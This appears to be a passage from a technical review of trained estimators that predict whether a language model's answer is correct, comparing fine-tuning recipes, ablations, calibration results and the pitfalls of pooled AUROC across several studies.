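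### Fine-tuning a language model

Xiao, Patil and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both started from language models with eight billion parameters. Such a model already knows many of the facts needed to check an answer, but updating all its weights takes a lot of memory. Both teams therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

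$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. At rank $r = 32$, which both teams used, the correction has 262,144 trainable numbers, 1.6% as many as the 16.8 million in $W$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 16 and corrected only the query and value matrices, which help control how information moves between words. They made one pass over the data. Hayes and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 64, corrected every linear layer, used a learning rate ten times higher and made three passes. Hayes and colleagues' recipe allows much larger changes to the starting model, but neither team compared the two recipes on the same data.

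Each training prompt in Pinocchio's format contains the question, the answer and, optionally, the names of the benchmark and the target model. It ends with a query about whether the answer is correct and two options, (i) for no and (ii) for yes. For example, GPT-4's answer "Presley" is wrong, so the correct next token is "i".

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The estimator uses only the logits of "i" and "ii", and converts them into a probability with the softmax function. Suppose that early in training the logits are 0.5 for "i" and 2.0 for "ii":

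$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{0.5} + e^{2.0}} = \frac{7.39}{1.65 + 7.39} = 0.82$$

If we ignore the small probability on other tokens, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.82) = 1.70$. The update raises the logit of "i" and lowers that of "ii". After many more examples, the logits for the same prompt might be 1.2 and 0.4, which gives a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 0.37. The score doesn't fall to zero, because training on similar-looking correct answers raises it.

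Only the final token, which carries the grade, counts towards the loss. If the estimator were also trained to predict the text of the answer, the many tokens in a typical answer would outweigh that one token, and training would mostly teach the estimator to write like the target model.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues use the same method with a differently worded prompt, which names the target model, shows the question and the reply, and asks for a lowercase "yes" or "no". This is P(True) applied to an outside model, with added training. Pinocchio's prompt puts any image before the question. When there is no image, Hayes and colleagues insert a small grey square so that every input has the same format.

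### Getting a score out of the estimator

A trained estimator could also write its confidence as a number, or a developer could read it from the network's internal activations. Hayes and colleagues compared several methods on a validation set:

| How the score is obtained | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The estimator writes a number | 0.749 |
| Softmax over the two token logits | 0.859 |
| Five passes with parts of the network randomly switched off | 0.859 |
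| A small classifier on the estimator's hidden states | 0.878 |
| Hidden states and token logits together | 0.884 |

The estimator's written percentages did far worse than its token logits, probably in part because it was trained only to choose between two tokens, never to write a percentage. Training it to write percentages would be harder, because answers are graded only as right or wrong, so there is no correct percentage to imitate. Xiao, Patil and colleagues chose token probabilities partly to avoid approximating target percentages.

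The classifier on hidden states gained another 0.019. It needs access to the estimator's internals, which the developer has even when the target model is a black box. Whether the gain justifies training and maintaining a second component depends on the application.

### Batch size and training time

The batch size is the number of examples that training averages over before each weight update. Xiao, Patil and colleagues varied it for a single-model estimator, trained only on Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Accuracy here is how often the estimator's yes-or-no verdict matched the grade.

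| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| ECE | 0.146 | 0.118 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.102 |

Calibration was best at a batch size of 16, while accuracy fell steadily as batches grew. But the table doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates. One pass over roughly 10,000 examples gives about 10,000 updates at batch size 1 and fewer than 80 at 128. With the largest batches, the estimator probably had too few updates to learn much.

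Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the poor calibration at batch size 1. In a separate test, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained an estimator for Llama 3.1 8B until its validation loss began to rise. Compared with their usual single pass, accuracy rose from 0.792 to 0.822 and AUROC from 0.857 to 0.894, while ECE rose only from 0.017 to 0.023. The cause may instead be noise, since each update at batch size 1 uses a single label of 0 or 1. These results suggest using a batch size near 16 and training for more than one pass, stopping when validation loss begins to rise.

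Recalibration fits a simple map from raw scores to probabilities on a small labelled sample, and it makes the choice of batch size less important. A spline (a smooth curve) lowered ECE from 0.066 to 0.010 for the estimator trained at batch size 4, and from 0.027 to 0.022 at 16. At batch size 1, the best of four recalibration methods still left an ECE of 0.034. The accuracies at 4 and 16 differ by 0.006, which is less than one standard error on a test set of about 3,500 answers, so a developer who plans to recalibrate can use either of these two sizes.

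### How much data and how large a model

Hayes and colleagues found that training on 2,000 graded answers gave 91% of Pinocchio's full-data performance, and 5,000 gave 96%. These percentages make small training sets look better than they are, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The full-data estimator scored 0.896 in this test, so the smaller sets correspond to about 0.82 and 0.86. Measured from the guessing baseline, 2,000 examples still gave 80% of the improvement, and 5,000 gave 91%.

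The estimator's size hardly mattered. Versions of Qwen3-VL with two, four and eight billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.857, 0.863 and 0.859, which show no trend. The version that Hayes and colleagues released has only 0.8 billion parameters and scored 0.861. That score is less comparable because the model comes from a newer family, Qwen3.5, and was tested only on text questions, since it can't read images.

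Size did matter on MMLU. Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of three sizes to judge one another's answers and their own, and measured accuracy:

| Target model | 4B estimator | 12B estimator | 27B estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.687 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.829 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.825 |

The largest estimator was the most accurate for every target model, probably because a larger model can answer more of MMLU's exam questions correctly and compare its answers with the replies. Many of Pinocchio's questions are hard even for the strongest models, so an estimator with eight billion parameters may rarely answer them correctly and has to rely on other signs. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a small estimator should be enough for very hard questions, while a larger one should help where it has a fair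 chance of answering correctly.

The estimator's AUROC also depends on how much of the answer it reads. Pinocchio normally reads up to 1,500 characters of the question and 800 of the answer, which gave an AUROC of 0.863. Lowering the answer limit to 400 characters reduced the AUROC to 0.836, and lowering it to 200 reduced it to 0.790. Raising the limit to 1,600 gave 0.869, with no further gain at 3,000. A limit of 1,600 therefore seems worth trying, although the best value will depend on how long the target model's answers are and where their conclusions appear.

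Training Pinocchio takes two to three hours on four A100 GPUs. Scoring an answer takes about 0.1 seconds on one GPU, because the estimator processes the text in one pass and generates none. Xiao, Patil and colleagues report a similar 0.125 seconds per answer.

### Putting graded examples in the prompt

Some developers can't fine-tune an estimator, or want to use a model that is too large to fine-tune. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested a method that leaves the estimator unchanged. For each new answer, a search program finds the five most similar examples among the target model's graded answers and adds them to the estimator's prompt with their grades. The estimator reasons about the new answer and, if still unsure, considers how the target model did on the similar questions. It then gives its confidence in the answer as a percentage.

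They tried this on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. The last row of the table is a fine-tuned single-model estimator for comparison.

| Estimator | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Gemma 3 27B | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, five examples | 0.166 | 0.785 | 0.155 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-32B, no examples | 0.161 | 0.833 | 0.166 | 0.725 |
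| Qwen3-32B, five examples | 0.103 | 0.862 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |

The examples helped the larger model on every measure but lowered the smaller model's AUROC for both targets. Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit. On TriviaQA, however, their examples raised the smaller model's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.855 for Llama and from 0.687 to 0.755 for Gemma. The smaller model may be able to use examples about short factual answers but not about long replies to exam questions.

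With examples in its prompt, Qwen3-32B ranked answers about as well as the fine-tuned 8B estimator, but its probabilities were much less accurate. It was also about twenty times slower, at 2.6 seconds per answer, because the prompt is several times longer and the model is larger and has to write out its reasoning. Scoring 3,511 test answers takes about two and a half hours, longer than training a single-model estimator. The method doesn't reduce the grading needed either, since the search used the same thousands of graded answers that the fine-tuned estimator was trained on.

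With a stronger model, prompting with examples can instead outperform fine-tuning. In the guardrail study, Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten graded examples from other datasets. With the best prompt for each guardrail, it judged 79% to 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 73% to 76% for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-5.4 is probably good at recognising harmful inputs without any examples, so this doesn't show that examples are better than training. The interface returned verdicts without token probabilities, so an operator couldn't adjust a threshold.

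An estimator can also use similar graded questions without being a large language model itself. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers on existing confidence scores and the target model's grades on the $k$ most similar questions. The classifiers also used each neighbour's similarity to the new question, and the mean and standard deviation of the grades and of the similarities. With one confidence score and ten neighbours, the input is 25 numbers. Mbacke et al. report that the classifiers consistently outperformed the original scores, though the best type of classifier varied between tasks. Adding the question's embedding did not consistently improve the results.

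This design needs little compute, but the classifier doesn't take the answer as input. If the existing confidence score is a poor verbalized confidence, the classifier is little better than an estimator that uses only the question.

### Asking the target model more questions

Some predictors need more from the target model than a single answer. The classifiers by Mbacke and colleagues can use scores based on repeated sampling, for example. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, instead ask the target model about 50 yes-or-no questions after it answers, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct. For the question $x$, the answer $a$ and follow-up question $q_j$, they record

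$$z_j = P(\text{yes} \mid x, a, q_j)$$

and train a linear classifier on these probabilities and a few other confidence scores. The follow-up questions don't even have to make sense. Unrelated sentences also produced useful signals, although real questions generally worked better.

The method did very well on three open Llama 3 models, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on two sets of open-ended questions. With Llama 3 8B on one of these sets, asking all 50 questions took 0.89 seconds per answer, while asking five to ten took 0.17 seconds and still gave an AUROC of about 0.90. But on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.71, and methods based on repeated sampling did better in three of the four comparisons. On mathematics and programming problems, the method did better than the alternatives, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.79 for the same two GPT models.

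Sam and colleagues call their method black-box, but they assume that the interface returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If it returns only text, a developer has to ask each follow-up question several times and count how often the reply is yes. Asking 50 questions ten times each would take 500 extra calls per answer. In a test with GPT-3.5, Sam and colleagues found that sampling lowered AUROC by less than two points, but the method scored only about 0.59 even with the true probabilities. Chance is 0.5, so the score could not have fallen much. The follow-up questions also have to go to the version of the target model that gave the answer, whereas an estimator that reads only text can still score old answers after the provider has withdrawn that version.

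## Checking what the estimator has learned to read

An estimator could give "Presley" a low score for several reasons. It may have learned that models often fail trick questions, in which case the score reflects the question's difficulty. It may encode the fact that the guitarist was Elvis Perkins. The reply may be worded like past wrong answers, for instance because its reasoning contradicts itself. Or the prompt may name GPT-4 or TruthfulQA, and the estimator may have learned how often errors occur with that model or benchmark.

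Difficulty and identity are the same for "Presley" and "Perkins" if one model gave both answers, so they can't separate the two. They can also mislead when conditions change. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts in common datasets. If a model is weak in history, a predictor may learn to distrust every history question. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets also list only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, and the predictor learns to expect failure on such questions. Seo and colleagues studied predictors that read a model's hidden states before it answered, and concluded that much of the predictors' reported performance came from the question. An estimator that reads text can learn the same patterns.

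### Removing parts of the input

A developer can test for a signal by removing the part of the input that carries it. If the developer retrains the estimator without that part, the drop in performance measures the information that only that part supplies. If the developer removes it only at test time, the drop measures how much the existing estimator relies on it, plus any error caused by the input being unlike the training data.

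Xiao, Patil and colleagues retrained their estimators on three versions of the MMLU data. One version had only the question, another added the letter of the chosen option, and the last had the full reply. They did this for a single-model estimator, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and for a multi-model estimator, trained on the answers of eight models. These are the results for judging Llama:

| Input | Accuracy, single-model | AUROC, single-model | Accuracy, multi-model | AUROC, multi-model |
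|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.704 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.745 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.852 |
| Question and full reply | 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.890 |

The question-only estimators do fairly well because they learn which kinds of question Llama gets wrong. Xiao, Patil and colleagues describe the multi-model estimator's 0.720 as 22 points above random. That comparison is generous, because an estimator that always answers "yes" is right as often as the target model is. Gemma 3 27B answers 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 0.788. The single-model estimator for Gemma reached only 0.796 with the full reply, although its AUROC was 0.811. AUROC is the better measure here because a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 however accurate the target model is.

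Xiao, Patil and colleagues attribute the gain from the answer letter to the estimator's own knowledge, which lets it compare the letter with the option it would choose. This is probably the main reason, and it fits the finding that their larger Gemma estimators do better. But the letter could help in other ways. If Llama tends to choose D when it is guessing, an estimator can learn to give D lower confidence without being able to answer any of the questions.

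They also note that the letter raised accuracy by about 7 points for the multi-model estimator and 4 for the single-model one, and infer that ways of using one's own knowledge transfer well between target models. The AUROCs don't support this inference, because they rose by about the same amount for both estimators, 0.071 and 0.075 respectively. The multi-model estimator's lead in AUROC was largest, at 0.046, when it saw only the question. For this target model, the multi-model estimator may have learned from the other models' answers mainly which questions are hard.

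Xiao, Patil and colleagues call the last gap, between the letter and the full reply, answer phrasing, and give the example of "I believe the answer is 4" compared with "4". But the full replies contain much more than that, and some replies to mathematics questions exceeded 1,000 tokens. They include facts and calculations that the estimator can check, so part of this gap may also come from the estimator's own knowledge. It would be more accurate to call the gap the value of everything in the reply except the letter.

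Ulmer and colleagues had earlier compared APRICOT with and without the answer:

| Target model and data | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.72 | 0.82 |

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the answer added 0.01, less than the standard error. APRICOT was in effect a question-only estimator in that setting, but its overall AUROC did not show this. A small encoder probably contains few trivia facts that GPT-3.5 lacks, and APRICOT's cluster targets did little to train it to detect errors in individual answers.

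### Removing names

To test how much the target model's identity matters, Xiao, Patil and colleagues retrained the multi-model estimator without the model's name. They used the version that sees only the answer letter, because the style of a full reply can reveal which model wrote it. Accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.763, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Removing the name therefore moved some scores across the 0.5 line between "no" and "yes" without much changing their order. That would make sense if the estimator mainly uses the name to infer how strong the target model is, since every Llama answer carries the same name. But in that case calibration should also have worsened, and ECE stayed at 0.034.

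A model or benchmark name can improve the ranking more when the test set mixes several target models or benchmarks. Pinocchio's prompt has a tag for each. Hayes and colleagues report that AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.850 without the model tag, and to 0.813 without either tag, so the benchmark tag seems to matter more. An ordinary user's question doesn't belong to any benchmark, which makes 0.813 the more relevant figure when no suitable tag is available. Even that figure may partly reflect knowledge of the benchmarks, because the estimator can often recognise one from the format of its questions.

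Hayes and colleagues also blanked the question at test time, without retraining. AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.805, or to 0.795 when they replaced the question with a note saying it had been redacted. The difference shows that the form of the replacement also has some effect.

They conclude that Pinocchio reads the answer and doesn't merely gauge difficulty. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they changed only the question field. The two tags stayed in the prompt, and the benchmark tag alone is a strong clue to difficulty. Much about the question can also be inferred from the reply. For example, a long derivation suggests a competition problem, and a single surname suggests a trivia question.

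This overlap makes it impossible to divide an estimator's performance into fixed shares for the question and the answer. Without the question, Pinocchio kept 84% of its advantage over guessing, and without the answer, Xiao, Patil and colleagues' multi-model estimator kept 72%. If both figures came from the same estimator, they would add up to 156%. A developer who adds the question and answer one at a time will attribute the information they share to whichever comes first.

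A harder test would pair each answer with the wrong question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with mathematical reward models by shuffling the questions among the solutions. Another of its tests replaced the numbers in a question with random ones. In both cases the input still looks normal, but a correct solution no longer answers the question. An estimator that checks answers against questions should then give a much lower score, while the score from one that responds to the look of a good solution would barely change.

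### Length and hedging

Answer length is an easy cue for an estimator to learn. Hayes and colleagues fitted a model that predicted correctness from length alone, and its AUROC was 0.570, so length by itself can't explain Pinocchio's 0.863. But in their model, the chance of being correct can only rise or only fall with length. It would miss a pattern in which both very short and very long replies tend to be wrong, or one in which length relates to correctness differently on different benchmarks.

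In the truncation test from the previous section, cutting the answers to 200 characters lowered AUROC more than blanking the question did, so the answers' content matters. The cut often removes both the reasoning and the conclusion, so this test doesn't show which of them the estimator depends on.

Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of hedging by editing the replies. Removing phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" from every reply changed AUROC from 0.8633 to 0.8642, and adding them changed it to 0.8573. The paper's text reports these changes as a rise of 0.0015 and a fall of 0.0185, but its table gives 0.0009 and 0.0060. This report uses the table's figures, which match the AUROCs listed beside them.

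Hayes and colleagues' table shows that adding hedges to every reply lowered Pinocchio's average score by 0.056. Most scores fell together, so their order hardly changed. The paper's conclusion that hedging words barely affect the score is therefore true only of the ranking. An operator who delivers answers above a fixed threshold would notice the difference if a new version of the target model hedged more. Removing hedges changed the average score by only 0.0002, perhaps because the original replies contained few of them.

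This small effect on the ranking is compatible with Xiao, Patil and colleagues' finding that phrasing matters, because the two experiments removed very different things. Hayes and colleagues removed hedging words, which are a tiny part of a typical reply, and left the facts, reasoning and structure intact. Xiao, Patil and colleagues removed everything but the letter. They also retrained the estimator, so their result measures how useful the rest of the reply is, while Hayes and colleagues measured how an already trained estimator responded to an edit.

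Other features of the wording may still affect Pinocchio's scores. Hayes and colleagues found 68 correct answers that scored below 0.1, many of them terse or in an unusual format. They also suggest that Pinocchio does poorly on the hardest benchmarks because even correct replies there are hedged. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a claim that hedging has no influence. To separate style from content, a developer could have another model rewrite all replies in one plain style, check that the answers and reasoning are unchanged, and score them again.

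### How pooled AUROC misleads

Most of the AUROCs above are pooled, meaning they compare every correct answer in the test set with every incorrect one, regardless of question. A pooled AUROC can be high even if the estimator cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same kind of question.

Suppose a test set has 100 answers from an easy benchmark, 90 of them correct, and 100 from a hard one, 10 of them correct. An estimator ignores the questions and answers, and gives every answer its benchmark's accuracy, 0.9 or 0.1. There are 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

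| Correct answer from | Incorrect answer from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | 8,100 | Correct answer scores higher |
| Same benchmark | Same benchmark | 1,800 | Tie |
| Hard benchmark | Easy benchmark | 100 | Incorrect answer scores higher |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000, or 0.90. Within each benchmark all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The scores are also perfectly calibrated, so ECE wouldn't expose the problem.

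Pooling can even rank two estimators in the wrong order. Suppose a second estimator has an AUROC of 0.80 within each benchmark, and its scores for correct answers have the same distribution on both benchmarks, as do its scores for incorrect answers. Its pooled AUROC is then also 0.80, so it looks worse than the first estimator, although only it can find errors within a benchmark. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, therefore summarise their results with the average over four parts of a benchmark instead of the pooled figure.

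Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If $\lambda$ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same group, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

The groups can be benchmarks or single questions. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, so most of the comparisons are between benchmarks. When the groups are questions and each has only one answer, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC includes no comparisons between answers to the same question.

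With many questions, $\lambda$ is small even if each has several answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how well a model's token-level certainty predicted whether its reasoning reached the right answer. On average, 99.05% of the correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions. For one certainty score, AUROC was 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, so it barely reflected the weak same-question result.

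Bulut reconstructed a probe that uses a model's hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning to predict whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem, so it had apparently learned to recognise hard problems.

A similar check is possible for Pinocchio, because Hayes and colleagues list the size and accuracy of each of the 20 benchmarks in its test set. Scoring every question with its benchmark's accuracy, as in the example, would give a pooled AUROC of about 0.75. This figure is slightly too high, since the accuracies come from the test answers themselves. Still, the improvement over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, is about two-thirds as large as that of Pinocchio, which reaches 0.863.

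Only about 4% of the correct-incorrect pairs in that test set come from the same benchmark. Replacing all of those comparisons with coin flips would lower the pooled AUROC by 0.014. The average AUROC within benchmarks, 0.793, is therefore more informative. It ranges from 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, to 0.557 on the image version of Humanity's Last Exam. The latter is based on 58 answers, 11 of them correct, and can't be distinguished from chance. An operator whose users all ask similar questions should expect an AUROC closer to that of the most similar benchmark than to the pooled 0.863.

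Difficulty is still a useful signal. If users ask a mixture of easy and hard questions, withholding answers to the hard ones prevents errors.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Questions within a benchmark also vary in difficulty. To control for this, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 test questions, with 2,389 answers in total, that at least one of Pinocchio's source models answered correctly and at least one answered incorrectly. They calculated AUROC separately for each question, and the average was 0.726. An estimator that used only the question would give every answer to it the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

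The fall from 0.863 to 0.726 does not cleanly measure how much Pinocchio relies on question difficulty, because the two figures come from different samples. The disagreement set has more answers than the 1,953 in the main test set. It also leaves out questions that all the models get right or all get wrong, which are the easiest for an estimator to score. On the disagreement questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.742, so comparing answers only within questions lowered it by just 0.016.

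| Comparison | Pinocchio's AUROC | What could still help it, besides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All test answers, pooled | 0.863 | Benchmark, question, target model |
| Average within benchmarks | 0.793 | Question, target model |
| Disagreement questions, pooled | 0.742 | Benchmark, question, target model |
| Average within disagreement questions | 0.726 | Target model |

Hayes and colleagues then used a permutation test to check whether the result could be luck. They kept Pinocchio's scores fixed and shuffled the correctness labels among the answers to each question. If three of a question's seven answers were correct, three were still correct after the shuffle, but they could be any three. This preserves each question's difficulty and breaks any link between the scores and which answers are right. The real pooled AUROC of 0.742 was higher than in every shuffled version ($p < 0.0001$),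 so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the test doesn't identify the signal responsible.

One candidate is the target model's identity. Some source models are stronger than others, so an estimator could achieve an AUROC above 0.5 within questions by always giving the highest score to the answer tagged with the strongest model's name. To test this, Hayes and colleagues swapped the answers to each question among the tags, so that an answer from GPT-5-mini might carry the tag of Claude Opus 5. Across 14,687 combinations of answer and tag, the scores predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.705. With seven source models, that total must include answers under their own tags, which make up about a sixth of it. Even so, the tag can't account for most of the result.

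However, the swap leaves the text unchanged, and the text may reveal which model wrote it. Pinocchio could have learned to recognise the stronger models' style and score it higher, regardless of the tag. Hayes and colleagues could check this by scoring each answer with its source model's overall accuracy and calculating how well that score ranks the same answers within questions. If its AUROC were close to 0.7, authorship might explain most of the result.

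Comparing several answers from the same model to the same question would hold both difficulty and authorship fixed. With only one answer per question, a developer can at least compare answers to questions of equal difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this on nine benchmarks with four models, and its method's lead in AUROC over verbalized confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05. For multi-step agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recommends also comparing attempts at the same step, since an attempt near its end may score higher just because it has got that far.

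Even a signal that separates two answers by the same model to the same question can be superficial. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the hidden states of a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. The hidden states came from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had committed to an answer. In 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words in the same text did so 75% of the time.

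Kirin then divided a larger set of 237 pairs by which attempt committed to its answer first. The probe was right 76% of the time when the incorrect attempt committed first, and 52% of the time in the other 52 pairs. It seems to have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which is useful on these puzzles but is not the same as recognising a mistake. A developer can divide same-question pairs by length or format in the same way, to check whether an estimator still prefers the correct answer when that cue favours the wrong one.

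## Comparing the estimator with the model's own confidence

An estimator is worth training only if it predicts correctness better than the confidence the target model can already supply. A fair comparison uses the same answers and labels for both, because AUROC and ECE depend on the mix of questions and on the grader's mistakes. It also recalibrates the model's raw verbalized confidence on some of the labels used to train the estimator, since an estimator trained on thousands of graded answers has already learned how often the target model is right. Recalibration may remove most of the calibration error in verbalized confidence, though it barely changes how the answers are ranked.

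*Confidence Comes from Experience* shows how to match the two sides. Its trained and recalibrated baselines all received exactly the graded outcomes that its own method used. The three main estimator projects gave their baselines much less:

| | APRICOT | Generalized Correctness Models | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers for the estimator | About 12,000 per model and dataset | Nearly 10,000 per model and dataset | 32,419 from seven models |
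| Own-confidence baselines | Token probability, verbalized confidence | P(True) | Verbalized confidence; sampling and token probability on open models |
| Graded answers for those baselines | 1,500 for token probability, none for verbalized confidence | None | Half the test set for verbalized confidence |

### APRICOT against token probability and verbalized confidence

In 2024 Ulmer and colleagues compared APRICOT with length-normalised token probability and with percentages that the target model stated. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

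| Target model and data | Token probability | Stated percentage | APRICOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.83, 0.09 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.69, 0.08 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.82, 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.01 | 0.72, 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70, 0.11 | 0.54, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.02 |

APRICOT had the best AUROC in every setting. Its lead over token probability was large on CoQA but only 0.03 to 0.04 on TriviaQA, and for GPT-3.5 the TriviaQA lead could be due to chance. A developer who could see token probabilities would have gained little from APRICOT on TriviaQA.

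Verbalized confidence sometimes had a lower ECE than the estimator. GPT-3.5 was right on 85% of the trivia questions, so it could achieve a low ECE by stating a confidence near 85% almost every time. Its AUROC was 0.63, which means its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Ulmer and colleagues also report ECEs of 0.00 to 0.02 when Vicuna described its confidence in words, but these low values aren't reliable evidence that it was well calibrated. A calibrated score of $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. On CoQA, Vicuna's phrases had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45, and the two figures can't both be right for the same set of answers. Vicuna gave a usable phrase for only 66% of the CoQA answers and 19% of the TriviaQA answers, so the two measures may have handled the missing phrases differently.

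### P(True) and prompted judges on exam and trivia questions

Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared their multi-model estimator with the P(True) of three open models on MMLU. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were absent from the estimator's training data.

| Target model | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, estimator | ECE, own P(True) | ECE, estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
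| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

The estimator's lead in AUROC over the model's own confidence varies widely with the target model, from 0.016 to 0.265. Llama's P(True) scores seem to have been saturated, with nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. When that happens, the ECE is close to the error rate of the yes-or-no verdicts, and Llama's verdicts were wrong on 20.2% of the answers, almost exactly its ECE. Recalibration could lower that ECE but would not improve how the scores rank the answers.

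The estimator's advantage was much smaller with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. The model's own verdicts matched the grades 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the estimator. The remaining advantage was mostly better calibration, which a developer might also get by recalibrating P(True) on a few hundred graded answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues did not include that baseline.

The verbalized confidences in their main tables appear to come from Qwen3 models grading the answers from outside. They are therefore prompted judges and say nothing about the target's own confidence. They do help to show what training adds, because Qwen3-8B is also the model that Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned. On TriviaQA:

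| Method | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Gemma 3 27B | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.136 | 0.821 | 0.158 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.151 | 0.856 | 0.154 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-8B, single-model estimator | 0.023 | 0.895 | 0.028 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-model estimator | 0.029 | 0.905 | 0.028 | 0.881 |

Fine-tuning on one target model's graded answers raised AUROC by 0.074 for Llama and 0.156 for Gemma. The fine-tuned 8B model also outperformed a prompted model four times its size. Training improved the ranking less on the SQL queries that Llama wrote for Spider, where an untrained P(True) score had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.929 for the multi-model estimator. But the untrained score was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.352, compared with 0.023 for the estimator.

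### Pinocchio against verbalized confidence

Hayes and colleagues gave labelled data to their verbalized baselines. They asked each target model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, then used half of the test answers to recalibrate these numbers with either Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. They also fitted a combined baseline, a logistic regression on the stated confidence and the logarithm of the answer's length.

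| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Verbalized confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Verbalized confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Verbalized confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Pinocchio is far better calibrated than raw verbalized confidence, as Hayes and colleagues emphasise. But every recalibrated version of verbalized confidence has a lower ECE than Pinocchio, whose advantage is in ranking. The isotonic version's ECE is less than a tenth of Pinocchio's.

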